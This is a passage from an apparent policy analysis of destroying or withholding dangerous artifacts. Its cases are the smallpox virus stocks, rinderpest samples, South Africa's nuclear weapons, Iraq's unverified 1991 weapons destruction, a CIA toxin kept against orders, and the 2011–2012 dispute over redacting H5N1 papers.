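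The last argument is that scientists no longer need the live virus. Asher reports that a 2010 review commissioned by WHO found the stocks served no essential public health purpose. Campaigners at the People's Health Movement described the review more cautiously at the time, saying in their *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that it had "effectively" concluded that the research programme was nearing its end. They argued that the number of projects should therefore have been falling towards zero, but it was rising. The research did not wind down in the following years either. The committee assessed ten continuing projects in 2018, and in 2021 the two laboratories had twelve approved between them.

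### What the live virus is still needed for

The American and Russian governments and many poxvirus researchers want to keep the stocks, and the advisory committee now recommends this by consensus. Supporters of retention argue that smallpox could come back from an undeclared stock or a laboratory that rebuilds the virus, and that the world would then need vaccines, tests and drugs known to work against the real virus. Some also want the stocks for basic science. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, pointed out that variola has a remarkable ability to modify the human immune response. Scientists were only beginning to understand the mechanisms, and studying them might require intact virus.

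Not all of this work requires variola, the live smallpox virus. Smallpox vaccines contain vaccinia, a related and much milder virus, so manufacturers can produce them without variola. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) put the world's vaccine stockpiles at 600 to 700 million doses. Experts have given different answers over the years about which remaining work depends on variola itself.

| Work | Institute of Medicine, 2009 | WHO committee, 2018 | WHO committee, 2023 |
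|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | Not needed. DNA and proteins from the virus are enough. | Members divided | Needed for further research on rapid tests |
| Vaccines | Needed only for newer types that leave no mark on the skin | Majority: not needed beyond studies already approved | Needed for gentler vaccines that can be made in quantity |
| Antiviral drugs | Needed for the last stages before approval | Majority: needed | Needed |

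In the vaccine row, the committee's answer changed from a majority "no" in 2018 to "yes" in 2023. The change may be justified, because the COVID-19 pandemic and the global mpox outbreak in between showed how badly countries can misjudge their stockpiles. The committee has since pulled back a little on tests, recommending in November 2024 that they be developed with as little live virus as possible.

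The drugs are the strongest part of the case for retention, but also the part where the goal has most clearly shifted. In July 2018 the United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox. That autumn the committee said it would be prudent to have a second drug that worked differently. The United States approved one, brincidofovir, in June 2021, and that November the committee noted that the programme was meeting its objectives (WHO, 2022). Russia approved a third drug, NIOCH-14, in 2022. Two years later the committee recommended that both laboratories continue developing more.

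The committee had a real reason for this. Early data had shown resistance to tecovirimat in a few mpox patients who needed long treatment, so the drug might fail in some smallpox patients too. But viruses can always become resistant to drugs, and somebody can always improve a vaccine. If those are grounds for keeping the virus, the 2002 condition can never be met. Quasi-option value is a reason to wait only if new information can change the decision, and the information that arrived in this case did not change it.

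The most thorough recent study is the one by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Their committee concluded that some research with live variola virus "remains essential" for the foreseeable future. It named three uses:

- developing animal models in which to test drugs and vaccines, since nobody can test them on people with smallpox
- fully verifying that those products work
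- developing certain targets for better treatments

It added that more basic research on the virus has merit even without an obvious link to an outbreak. CDC gave the committee examples of current work, including two projects that American drug regulators had requested. One was to test tecovirimat against a wider range of strains, and the other was to supply comparative data on MVA-BN. Part of the need for live virus therefore comes from what regulators ask for, and they could ask for something else. They approved tecovirimat based mainly on tests in monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox.

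The study listed the benefits of having the virus but did not weigh them against the dangers. It did not endorse keeping the stocks, although people sometimes cite it as if it had. Its committee was not asked to choose between destruction and retention, and it thought the choice involved information beyond its remit. It also did not assess in detail how likely an outbreak was or what risks the research carried. A government that has the virus requested the study to help with its position for the 2024 Assembly. Two of the committee's fourteen members had also served on WHO's advisory committee, one of them as CDC's representative, though such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. The Institute of Medicine's *Live Variola Virus* (2009) had the same gap, because its committee was not asked to make the choice either.

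Mpox is the most concrete success that defenders of retention can cite. When the disease spread around the world in 2022, health workers already had a vaccine and a drug that companies had developed for smallpox. The vaccine has been valuable, but the drug, tecovirimat, has so far been a disappointment. In August 2024 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it had not cleared mpox lesions any faster than a placebo in a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Both products also owe more to smallpox preparedness funding than to the frozen stocks. Researchers developed them largely by experimenting on related viruses, with supporting studies on variola. The National Academies suggest that direct investment in drugs for the poxviruses now circulating would probably be more immediately useful, and could also help prepare for smallpox. Mpox is therefore a much stronger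 reason to fund poxvirus research than to keep variola.

### What has gone wrong so far

In June 2014 workers clearing out a US government laboratory on the NIH campus in Maryland found sixteen old vials that were labelled as smallpox or looked as if they might contain it. Six did, and the virus in all six was still viable after about sixty years. One of the strains was new to science. WHO staff and other witnesses watched the samples being destroyed after CDC had analysed them.

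Both sides cite the vials. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* takes them as a sign that destroying the official stocks would be pointless, because nobody can be confident that there are no others. The discovery does show that the world could not be sure of being rid of the virus, but it also shows that one of the two countries entrusted with smallpox had lost track of some for decades, on the campus of its main medical research agency. CDC protected people in 2014 by recognising the virus and containing it. That takes a secure laboratory and a good test, and according to the Institute of Medicine, a test can be built from DNA and proteins.

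The official laboratories have had trouble as well. In April 2021 one of CDC's two long-term stores failed, and staff moved the samples to another freezer until 2 August. CDC reported that it had followed its procedures and told WHO in writing. At the time it held 360 distinct isolates (virus samples from different sources), while VECTOR held 120 strains. The failure was minor, but freezers will continue to break down for as long as the laboratories keep the stocks.

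The explosion at VECTOR was more alarming. On 16 September 2019 a gas cylinder blew up during repair work in one of its buildings, starting a fire, breaking windows and burning a worker. Russian officials said that there were no dangerous organisms in the room. They may well have been right, but outsiders had little way to check. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists a visit to VECTOR that ended in February 2019 and then none until October 2023. WHO was supposed to inspect the laboratory every two years, but it postponed inspections because of the pandemic, so its inspectors did not return until four years after the explosion.

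Smallpox is not known to have escaped from either site since the early 1980s, but the record is too short to show how small the risk of such a rare event is. If each site had a 3.5 per cent chance of an escape every year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 86 site-years (two sites over 43 years). The true risk is probably far lower, given how rarely anyone handles the live virus and how many precautions they take. But the evidence for that has to come from the engineering and the inspections.

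### Once somebody can rebuild the virus

Synthetic biology has invalidated both sides' assumption in the 1990s that destroying the last samples would put an end to variola virus, apart from any hidden stocks. In 2015 a group of experts convened by WHO concluded that the technology had increased the risk of smallpox returning. The following year WHO tightened its rules. Only the two official laboratories may hold more than a fifth of the virus's DNA, and nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to produce live virus from DNA. These rules are recommendations and bind scientists only where governments write them into law.

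The National Academies concluded in 2024 that smallpox could still return even if every existing collection were certain to be destroyed. They also expect AI to help predict how the virus might evolve, but also to help someone who wants to make existing treatments useless.

Scientists had sequenced a full smallpox genome by 1994, partly so that they could do without the virus itself. That sequence now keeps destruction of the stocks from being final, because it could be used to synthesise the virus. A 2024 briefing from the People's Health Movement, also titled *Smallpox eradication*, wrongly says that nobody had sequenced the virus by 1996. It calls it ironic that the danger of synthesis would not exist if the stocks had been destroyed that year "as originally mandated", but the Assembly's deadline was 1999. The advisory committee has since asked for the sequences of all available isolates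 to be made public as soon as possible. That helps people who design tests and drugs, but it is an odd request from a body whose original task was to help carry out a resolution on destroying the virus.

Destroying the stocks would protect less against a hostile state than it would have in 1980, because the virus could now be synthesised, but it would still eliminate the risk of an accident at the two laboratories that hold them. The only proven harm from stored smallpox since eradication began to look certain was the Birmingham outbreak, so the risk of an accident deserves more weight than it usually gets in a debate dominated by terrorism.

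Those who want to keep the virus say that destroying it is pointless because laboratories can recreate it. If so, there is also less reason to fear that destruction would be an irreversible mistake. The official laboratories could recreate the virus if they ever badly needed it, although they would have to get WHO's ban lifted first, and the rebuilt virus might not replace a collection of several hundred natural isolates.

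### The horsepox paper

The possibility became much harder to ignore when three researchers rebuilt horsepox, an extinct or nearly extinct relative of smallpox. David Evans and Ryan Noyce worked at the University of Alberta, and Seth Lederman ran Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which paid for the project in the hope of a better smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but the worry was that the work would help others make a virus that is.

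They told WHO's advisory committee in 2016, and the press reported the work in 2017. Other journals turned the paper down before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. The journal's dual-use research committee had reviewed it and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, partly because the methods were already known.

Critics disputed the benefits as much as the risks. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. He also objected that a private company could sponsor such work without proper oversight. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security questioned whether anyone should do an experiment to show that something dangerous can be done. Noyce and Evans replied that attempts to hold back technology have failed for centuries. They thought it better to regulate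 what people make with it and plan for the risks.

The main idea hazard was the news that the work had succeeded, and that was public by 2017, before the paper came out. Rejecting the paper could therefore have protected only the details. How much those would help a would-be attacker depends on how much of the difficulty lies in skill that no paper conveys, and both sides were mostly guessing about that.

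The claim that the world needed the warning is weak. WHO's experts had reached their conclusion about synthesis in 2015, and WHO had revised its rules by January 2016, both before the horsepox team reported to the committee. Some politicians and journalists paid attention for the first time, but the people responsible for smallpox already knew. The main justification for the paper therefore has to be the vaccine it was meant to lead to, and better vaccines were well advanced by then. On balance, the critics seem to have been right that publishing the full method added a small risk for little benefit. But they objected late. They needed to object before the experiment was done, and at that point no authority had clear responsibility for stopping it.

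### Who could carry out a decision to destroy

Suppose the 2029 review comes out in favour of destruction. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, so in practice each government with a stock has always had a veto. Neither has any reason to act first. If only one of them destroyed its virus, the other would have the world's last official supply. (Rinderpest, a cattle disease eradicated in 2011, left its virus in many more countries, yet several of them have since destroyed their samples.)

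On 22 January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO, as CDC announced in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). One of the two stocks now belongs to a country outside the organisation meant to supervise it. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) sent that March, twenty senators asked the administration whether it still recognised WHO's authority over inspections of the American stock. They warned that if the United States neglected its obligations, Russia might feel free to do the same.

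The inspections have continued so far. WHO visited VECTOR in November 2025. Its inspectors spent five days at CDC in the spring of 2026, three months after the withdrawal, and WHO (2026) reported no issues that required immediate correction, though it asked for a plan to follow up on its findings. CDC staff used to take part in the inspections of VECTOR, and the senators also wanted to know whether they still could. If they can't, the United States will have to rely on an organisation it has just left to report what is in the Russian freezers, and it is unlikely to destroy its own stock in that case.

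## When has destruction worked, and when has it backfired?

The holders of the smallpox stocks have argued for decades about destroying them but have not done so. Other holders have gone ahead with destruction, and four cases are well documented: rinderpest, a cattle virus; South Africa's nuclear weapons; Iraq's chemical and biological weapons; and a poison that President Nixon ordered the US government to destroy in 1970. The results were mixed, partly because a holder usually wants both to eliminate the artifact and to give other people good reason to believe it is gone. Iraq got rid of its weapons but could not prove it. The CIA kept some of the poison for five years while its own leaders believed it was gone.

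### Rinderpest

Rinderpest could kill nearly every animal in a herd of cattle. In May 2011 it became the first animal disease to be eradicated worldwide, but in a survey that year, 44 laboratories in 35 countries reported still keeping the virus in some form, including live vaccine. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) pressed them to destroy their material or send it to an approved site, and by 2021 only 14 institutes in 12 countries still had any. According to Bataille and Baron (2024), this effort to find live virus and persuade countries to give it up is the most important step taken to keep the disease from returning.

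The Pirbright Institute in Surrey, England, held most of the world's laboratory samples of rinderpest, according to BBC News' *Largest world stock of animal-killing virus destroyed by UK lab*. Its scientists first sequenced the full genome of every distinct sample, including 51 wild strains, so that they could recover the viruses if anyone needed them. They then destroyed more than 2,500 samples, some dating from the 1950s, and BBC journalists watched them destroy the last ones. The title of the institute's announcement, *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019), is slightly misleading, because the institute kept a minimal number of reference samples. Pirbright Institute's *Rinderpest destruction what happens next* explains that it also agreed to share its inventories, so that other laboratories could destroy duplicates knowing that the genetic data was safe.

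Eight sites have approval to hold rinderpest virus: two in Japan and one each in Britain, China, Ethiopia, France, India and the United States. WOAH's draft resolution *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026) would extend their approval for another three years. On its website, WOAH counts twelve institutions with samples, so four apparently hold them without approval.

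Each approved site must record what enters and leaves its store, report every year, ask permission before any experiment and pay for its own inspections. The sites also contribute to a global vaccine reserve, which probably made it much easier to give up everything else. Manufacturers make the vaccine from weakened strains, so they don't need the wild ones.

WOAH now regards only vaccines and the material for making them as essential, and wants laboratories to destroy the rest. Yet six of the eight sites would keep their approval to store material other than vaccine stocks, and nearly all of that material is non-essential by WOAH's definition. Somebody has to take in the samples that other laboratories want to get rid of. But the sites are told to work towards "an ever-reducing inventory", with no date for reaching zero, and the smallpox stocks show that an open-ended arrangement can last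 a long time.

Rinderpest virus can now escape from only twelve institutions, down from 44 laboratories in 2011. This is a better argument for destruction than the fact that the disease has not returned. That is weak evidence, because it had not returned in the eight years before Pirbright destroyed its stocks either.

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa had six complete nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. Workers removed the highly enriched uranium that fuels the explosion, melted it down and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991. Ten days later an agreement came into force that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the country's nuclear material.

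South Africa's first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) left out its nuclear weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, and in 1992 the agency reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium accounts. On 17 March 1993 President de Klerk ordered the programme's documents destroyed, which took six days. On 24 March he told parliament that the weapons had existed, while two IAEA inspectors were in the country checking the inventory.

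The agency therefore had to confirm the end of a programme whose weapons it had never seen. It did this mainly by accounting for the uranium, as the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes. All the weapons uranium had come from one pilot plant. Inspectors used thousands of the plant's operating records to estimate how much it could have produced, and the estimate was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. They then checked the records of transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the bombs, and found that all the highly enriched uranium sent to Armscor had been returned.

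For the other parts of the bombs, the inspectors had log books describing how workers had built each weapon, and short handwritten lists of what the workers had later taken apart. Some damaged components also survived, and the inspectors found that their identification numbers matched those in the records.

South Africa's records of its nuclear weapons programme had gaps. Staff had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. Nor had anyone kept records of dismantling the first device, which was built for a demonstration test. The IAEA therefore concluded only that its findings were "consistent with the declared scope" of the programme and that it had found no indication that any sensitive parts remained in usable form. This is weaker than proof, but inspectors who arrive after the dismantling can seldom do better.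 The agency did not give South Africa its broadest assurance until 2010, when it concluded that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

Robert Kelley, an American and the only weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff, investigated South Africa's claim to have built and destroyed nuclear bombs. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) compares this work with later inspections in Iraq and Libya. His first lesson is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. He complains that South Africa left his team dependent on circumstantial data.

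That seems right about the accounts but not about the designs. A bomb design could help the next builder, while a ledger showing where the uranium went mainly helps an inspector. The IAEA asked South Africa to destroy the remaining drawings, photographs and components that could reveal how the weapons worked. It asked the government to keep the archive records for three more months in case questions came up, and then to destroy those too. The verification succeeded because enough of the accounts had survived when South Africa destroyed the designs.

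One of the agency's criteria for counting a component as destroyed was that restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than building a new one. It applied much the same standard to two shafts in the Kalahari desert that South Africa had dug for underground tests. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill them with sand and reinforced concrete.

South Africa destroyed its bombs but kept the uranium, the ingredient that is hardest to obtain. It still had hundreds of kilograms in a form suitable for weapons, under IAEA inspection, and used it to make medical isotopes. Kelley attributes this to trust in South Africa. By contrast, outside pressure forced Libya to give up its nuclear material, down to a single storage cylinder. Nothing suggests South Africa has tried to rebuild its weapons, and the IAEA stopped monitoring the old equipment in 2004.

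The IAEA was less careful with its own records. It lost the files on its day-to-day work in South Africa in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, they were shredded, according to Kelley. Nobody can now use those files to check the agency's conclusion.

### Iraq's secret destruction

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council told it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. Inspectors from a new UN commission, UNSCOM, arrived within weeks. That July, by Iraq's later account, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ordered staff to destroy much of what remained without telling the inspectors. They got rid of filled bombs and warheads, stores of chemical and biological agents, ingredients, missiles and launchers. Iraq also said that it had destroyed most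 of the documents.

Iraq said it had secretly destroyed items in 1991 because they would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong the process", according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a report by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM. The secrecy had the opposite effect, because inspectors had to work out everything Iraq had made or imported, then subtract what it had used, lost in the bombing or handed over. The remainder had either been destroyed in 1991 or was still hidden, and without reliable records the inspectors could not tell which.

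Iraq's other conduct gave inspectors little reason to take its word. It had disguised its main biological weapons plant as a civilian factory and admitted only in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents on a large scale. Even then it denied having put any into weapons. After Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan the next month, Iraq handed over boxes of weapons documents stored at his chicken farm and made new declarations that contradicted the old ones. Inspectors learned a lot about the programmes from the boxes, although the records were incomplete. The boxes also showed that Iraq had been withholding documents while saying that most were gone.

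Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. By the end of February 2003 they had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, nearly always with prompt access. These inspections did little to settle what had happened in 1991. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) states that a lack of documents or other evidence was the most common reason for listing items as unaccounted for. Iraq's new declaration was more than 12,000 pages long but contained little new evidence about the banned weapons.

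Inspectors could check some items by examining and counting their remains. In February 2003 Iraq dug up two complete aerial bombs at a site where it said it had destroyed biological weapons, along with fragments of what it said were 118 more. Liquids were harder to check. Iraq proposed a technical method for measuring how much liquid it had disposed of in 1991, but UNMOVIC's experts were "not very hopeful" that it would produce meaningful results.

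The remaining source of evidence was the people who had carried out the destruction. Iraq supplied lists of their names only that February, almost twelve years afterwards. In March, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that he needed above all credible accounts, or the banned items themselves "if they exist", according to a text published by the Acronym Institute. By then his inspectors had conducted 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The lists included scientists who had helped destroy anthrax, but the UN withdrew the inspectors before they could interview those scientists. Iraq insisted, in a statement carried by ReliefWeb, that its account was "not a mere allegation".

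The United States and its allies invaded later that month. American searchers later found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. The 1991 destruction had therefore been largely real, but Iraq had received almost no credit for it.

The missing records do not fully explain the war. They let governments that favoured war treat every unexplained quantity as a possible hidden weapon, and UNMOVIC could not contradict them. But Kelley, who worked on the nuclear inspections, thinks the United States was clearly determined to fight by 2002, and the nuclear evidence supports him. The United States had suggested that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were for enriching uranium, but inspectors went through the files of trading companies in Baghdad and found that the tubes were for rockets. Suspicious ring magnets turned out to be for loudspeakers. The nuclear inspectors documented that Iraq had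 no nuclear programme, and the invasion went ahead anyway. Full records from 1991 would have let UNMOVIC close many of its cases and made the war harder to justify, but they probably would not have stopped it.

Other governments with such weapons may conclude that giving them up is dangerous. Kelley notes that many media reports draw this lesson from the death of Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up his nuclear programme after the invasion of Iraq. He objects that Libya had little more than a cache of documents and no means of using them. His objection is fair for Libya, but it does not apply to Iraq, which once had a large arsenal.

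### The CIA's shellfish toxin

Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the ban to toxins (poisons made by living things) on 14 February 1970. The policy worked well for the main American stockpile, which the Army destroyed at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas under a plan Nixon had approved. The Army reported in November 1972 that it had finished, at a cost of $15 million.

Toxins in laboratories received less attention. Officials told laboratory staff to dispose of any excess by standard procedures. Pentagon investigators looked into this in 1975 and found no record of the amounts, according to the *Testimony of Robert T. Andrews*. Andrews, a Pentagon legal adviser, was testifying to the Church Committee, which was investigating the intelligence agencies under Senator Frank Church. One of the laboratories was at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the Army kept a small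 stock of poisons for the CIA.

In May 1975 the CIA searched its storerooms and found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault. The director, William Colby, told the Senate in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* (Colby, 1975) that a branch chief had decided on his own, after talking to the project officer, to keep the toxin. He thought it was so costly and difficult to isolate that destroying it made no sense, "particularly when there would be no future source". When he later passed on an instruction to destroy the CIA's material at Fort Detrick, he did not include the toxin, which the CIA already had in its possession.

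It is still unclear how far the order got. Time reported that Richard Helms, the director in 1970, recalled giving it orally. Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of the toxin, told the Church Committee that he had never received the order.

The inventories also missed the toxin. On 17 February 1970, three days after Nixon's announcement, staff at Fort Detrick listed slightly more than 2 grams. An Army report from the previous June had shown 5.193 grams, and witnesses said that the CIA owned about 5 grams. No inventory that the Pentagon could find had ever shown 11 grams. The toxin may have left for the CIA the day before the count, but labels on the containers carried an inventory date of 18 February, the day after the count. Andrews told the Church Committee that the timing struck him as "very unusual" too. The investigators also learned that the toxin had gone to more than 60 other institutions,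 some abroad, and Andrews knew of no express authority for sending it.

The discovery depended on luck and on Colby's repeated instructions to staff to report questionable past activities. In April 1975 an officer with no direct part in the project mentioned the work at Fort Detrick. People who knew the project thought the stock was gone, but they could find no record confirming it, so the CIA searched and found the toxin in the vault, where it might otherwise have remained.

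The toxin eventually went to medical researchers through the National Institutes of Health, according to the University of Bristol's *Saxitoxin* (1998), which calls its survival lucky. That benefit is a poor argument for disobeying the order, because no researcher could use the toxin while it was a secret. The branch chief could have asked to add it to the stock that the government allowed to be kept openly for defensive research.

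### The conditions that mattered

| Case | Full inventory first? | Witness? | Records afterwards? | Fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinderpest | Largely, after repeated surveys | Journalists at Pirbright | Shared inventories and gene sequences | Vaccine, sequences and approved stores |
| South Africa | Yes for weapons uranium, no for other grades | None for the bombs | Uranium accounts and build logs | The uranium itself, under inspection |
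| Iraq | None that inspectors could rely on | None | Few, and mostly late | None declared, though it hid its biological plant |
| CIA toxin | No | None | None for the laboratory amounts | A legal research stock |

Destruction has to start with a full inventory, because a witness can confirm only the destruction of material that someone presents. The inventory also has to cover material the holder has given away, which at Fort Detrick would have meant writing to more than 60 institutions. Lists made from memory or old paperwork are not enough. After the discovery of the forgotten smallpox vials, the National Institutes of Health searched its other buildings and found five more kinds of dangerous agent stored improperly, PBS reported.

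Whoever witnesses the destruction should have some reason to look for leftovers. Journalists at Pirbright could confirm that the last samples were destroyed, but probably not that the freezers held nothing else. Iraq chose to work in secret even though UN inspectors were in the country. Witnessed destruction can still leave questions, however. UN inspectors in Iraq once asked about a building they had blown up themselves, and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they had destroyed it. Kelley now thinks inspectors should have kept the harmless remnants as evidence.

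Records help only if the other side believes them. In 2003 a French-led team searching computers at Iraqi trading companies made two exact copies of each hard drive, took one and left the other with the Iraqis under seal. It also calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit, so neither side could tamper with the evidence without the other finding out. The same method would work for an inventory or a log of destruction, but it would not show that a file had no other copies, which is the main difficulty with deleting an AI model.

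People usually keep a fallback in case someone needs the material again, but the CIA case suggests that having one also makes them more likely to obey orders to destroy the material. The branch chief kept the toxin because he thought nobody could ever replace it, whereas Pirbright's scientists had the sequences and could destroy their samples. But a fallback also makes the destruction less final. Someone could use the sequences to rebuild the rinderpest virus, as with smallpox, and South Africa could have made new bombs from its uranium. The holder has to guard the fallback almost as carefully as the original, unless it is fairly harmless, like a vaccine.

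### Whether four cases can prove this

These four cases are a small sample, and a biased one because the public record leaves out only copies that were quietly destroyed and hidden copies that nobody found. The CIA's store is known only because an officer spoke up, and we can't estimate how many others were never discovered. None of the four involves an adversary known to have tried to get the artifact and failed because it was gone, so they are better evidence about verification than about how much safety destruction adds.

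Other differences between the cases could explain the results without any of these conditions. South Africa invited the inspectors in because it wanted to end its international isolation, while Iraq had lost a war and resented them. Kelley warns against treating any of the inspections he took part in as a model for the next one. Good records may just be a sign that a government intends to be honest, in which case making a dishonest government keep them would achieve little.

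Comparing different parts of the same case avoids some of this difficulty. South Africa was equally cooperative about all its uranium, but inspectors could trace only the highly enriched kind through the records in both directions. For the natural and depleted kinds, they could say only that nothing suggested substantial amounts were missing. Nixon's policy covered both the weapons stockpile and the laboratory toxins. The Army destroyed the stockpile under a detailed plan and recorded the destruction. There was no such plan or record for the toxins, and 11 grams of them went astray.

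Iraq offers a similar contrast, since the same government satisfied the nuclear inspectors but not those looking for chemical and biological weapons. This comparison is less clean, because uranium is easier to trace than anthrax and the IAEA had overseen the removal of nuclear material from Iraq in the 1990s. But Iraq could have had that supervision for its other weapons too if it had waited for the inspectors before destroying them in the summer of 1991.

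## Does it help to publish a dangerous result with parts left out?

Destroying an artifact deprives everyone of it, including people who could have used it to protect others. Partial withholding is meant to avoid that loss by making the finding public but not the instructions for reproducing it. In the best-known attempt, in December 2011, the US government asked two journals to remove details from two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The journals were willing to do so if scientists with a real need could still get the missing parts, but six months later both papers had been published in full.

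H5N1 mostly infects birds. People rarely catch it, but of the 860 confirmed human cases that Lewis and colleagues cite for 2003 to 2018, 454 were fatal. The true death rate may be lower, because people with mild infections do not always see a doctor. The virus does not spread easily from person to person. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wanted to know whether that could change. With money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), both produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people.

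### The advice to cut the papers

Fouchier presented his results at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. According to his group's account in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), the lecture described the data, "although not in complete detail". He submitted a paper to *Science* at about the same time. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

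Both manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government. Eight members received copies by courier that October, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The board could not stop publication, but in December it voted unanimously to recommend that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments.

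The board wanted everyone to know that H5N1 could come to spread between mammals, which was a useful warning, but only approved scientists to know how the two groups had made it happen. NIH passed on the advice in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), called it non-binding and promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the details.

The journals' cooperation depended on that promise. *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" for getting the missing parts to responsible scientists who asked for them (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*), but no such plan existed.

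### The reversal

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. The pause ended up lasting a year, but it did not settle what to do with the work already done.

In February 2012, WHO brought 22 experts to Geneva to discuss whether to publish the H5N1 studies in full or with details left out. Both lead researchers and the editors of the two journals took part. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the participants agreed unanimously that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the redacted details. Most therefore preferred to publish everything, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the studies,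 did not support full publication. There was less disagreement about the altered viruses, which would stay in the high-security laboratories that already held them, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012).

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their manuscripts. The board heard unpublished data on the virus in the field and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

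Board members gave different reasons for the reversal. The official reason was that the revised papers looked less dangerous and more useful than the originals. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, told Holtcamp that this was only part of the reason: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". In a leaked letter, Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, accused officials of choosing the agenda and the speakers to get the result they wanted.

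Whatever their motives, the officials had essentially ruled out redaction, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, so members had to vote for full publication or none. The vote therefore shows that twelve members preferred publishing everything to publishing nothing, but not that they had stopped believing in the compromise they had all backed in December. In the same report, the board even advised that the manuscript leave out a small amount of further information it had discussed, which would help somebody build a more dangerous virus.

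In April the NIH director announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, noted that Fouchier's work was also subject to Dutch law and that the Dutch government had not finished reviewing it.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government treated sending Fouchier's paper to a foreign journal as an export of sensitive technology. Slides on the dispute from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, describe an export licence as "the only instrument available". Fouchier at first planned to publish without one, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

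Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle. A district court ruled in September 2013 that the government had been right to demand a licence. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling. It held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for the licence and received it (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). After three years of litigation, the courts had still not settled whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper.

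### Why nobody could share the missing parts

When a paper is redacted, someone has to keep the missing details, decide who qualifies to see them, verify applicants' identities, send the details securely and respond if a recipient leaks them. For H5N1, the applicants would have included flu laboratories and health ministries in many countries, some of them on poor terms with the United States. Berns said that no agency was willing to do this job.

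A contributor to *The fight over flu* wanted an international body, ideally WHO, to approve both the research and the people who could read it. Readers might see the papers only on a screen, and a database would record who had seen them and what they did with the information. The design was sensible, and WHO already oversaw smallpox research in a similar way, but that research takes place in two laboratories, while surveillance of H5N1 needs many. WHO's rules would also have needed national laws to back them. The experts in Geneva thought the world might need such a system one day but could not wait for it.

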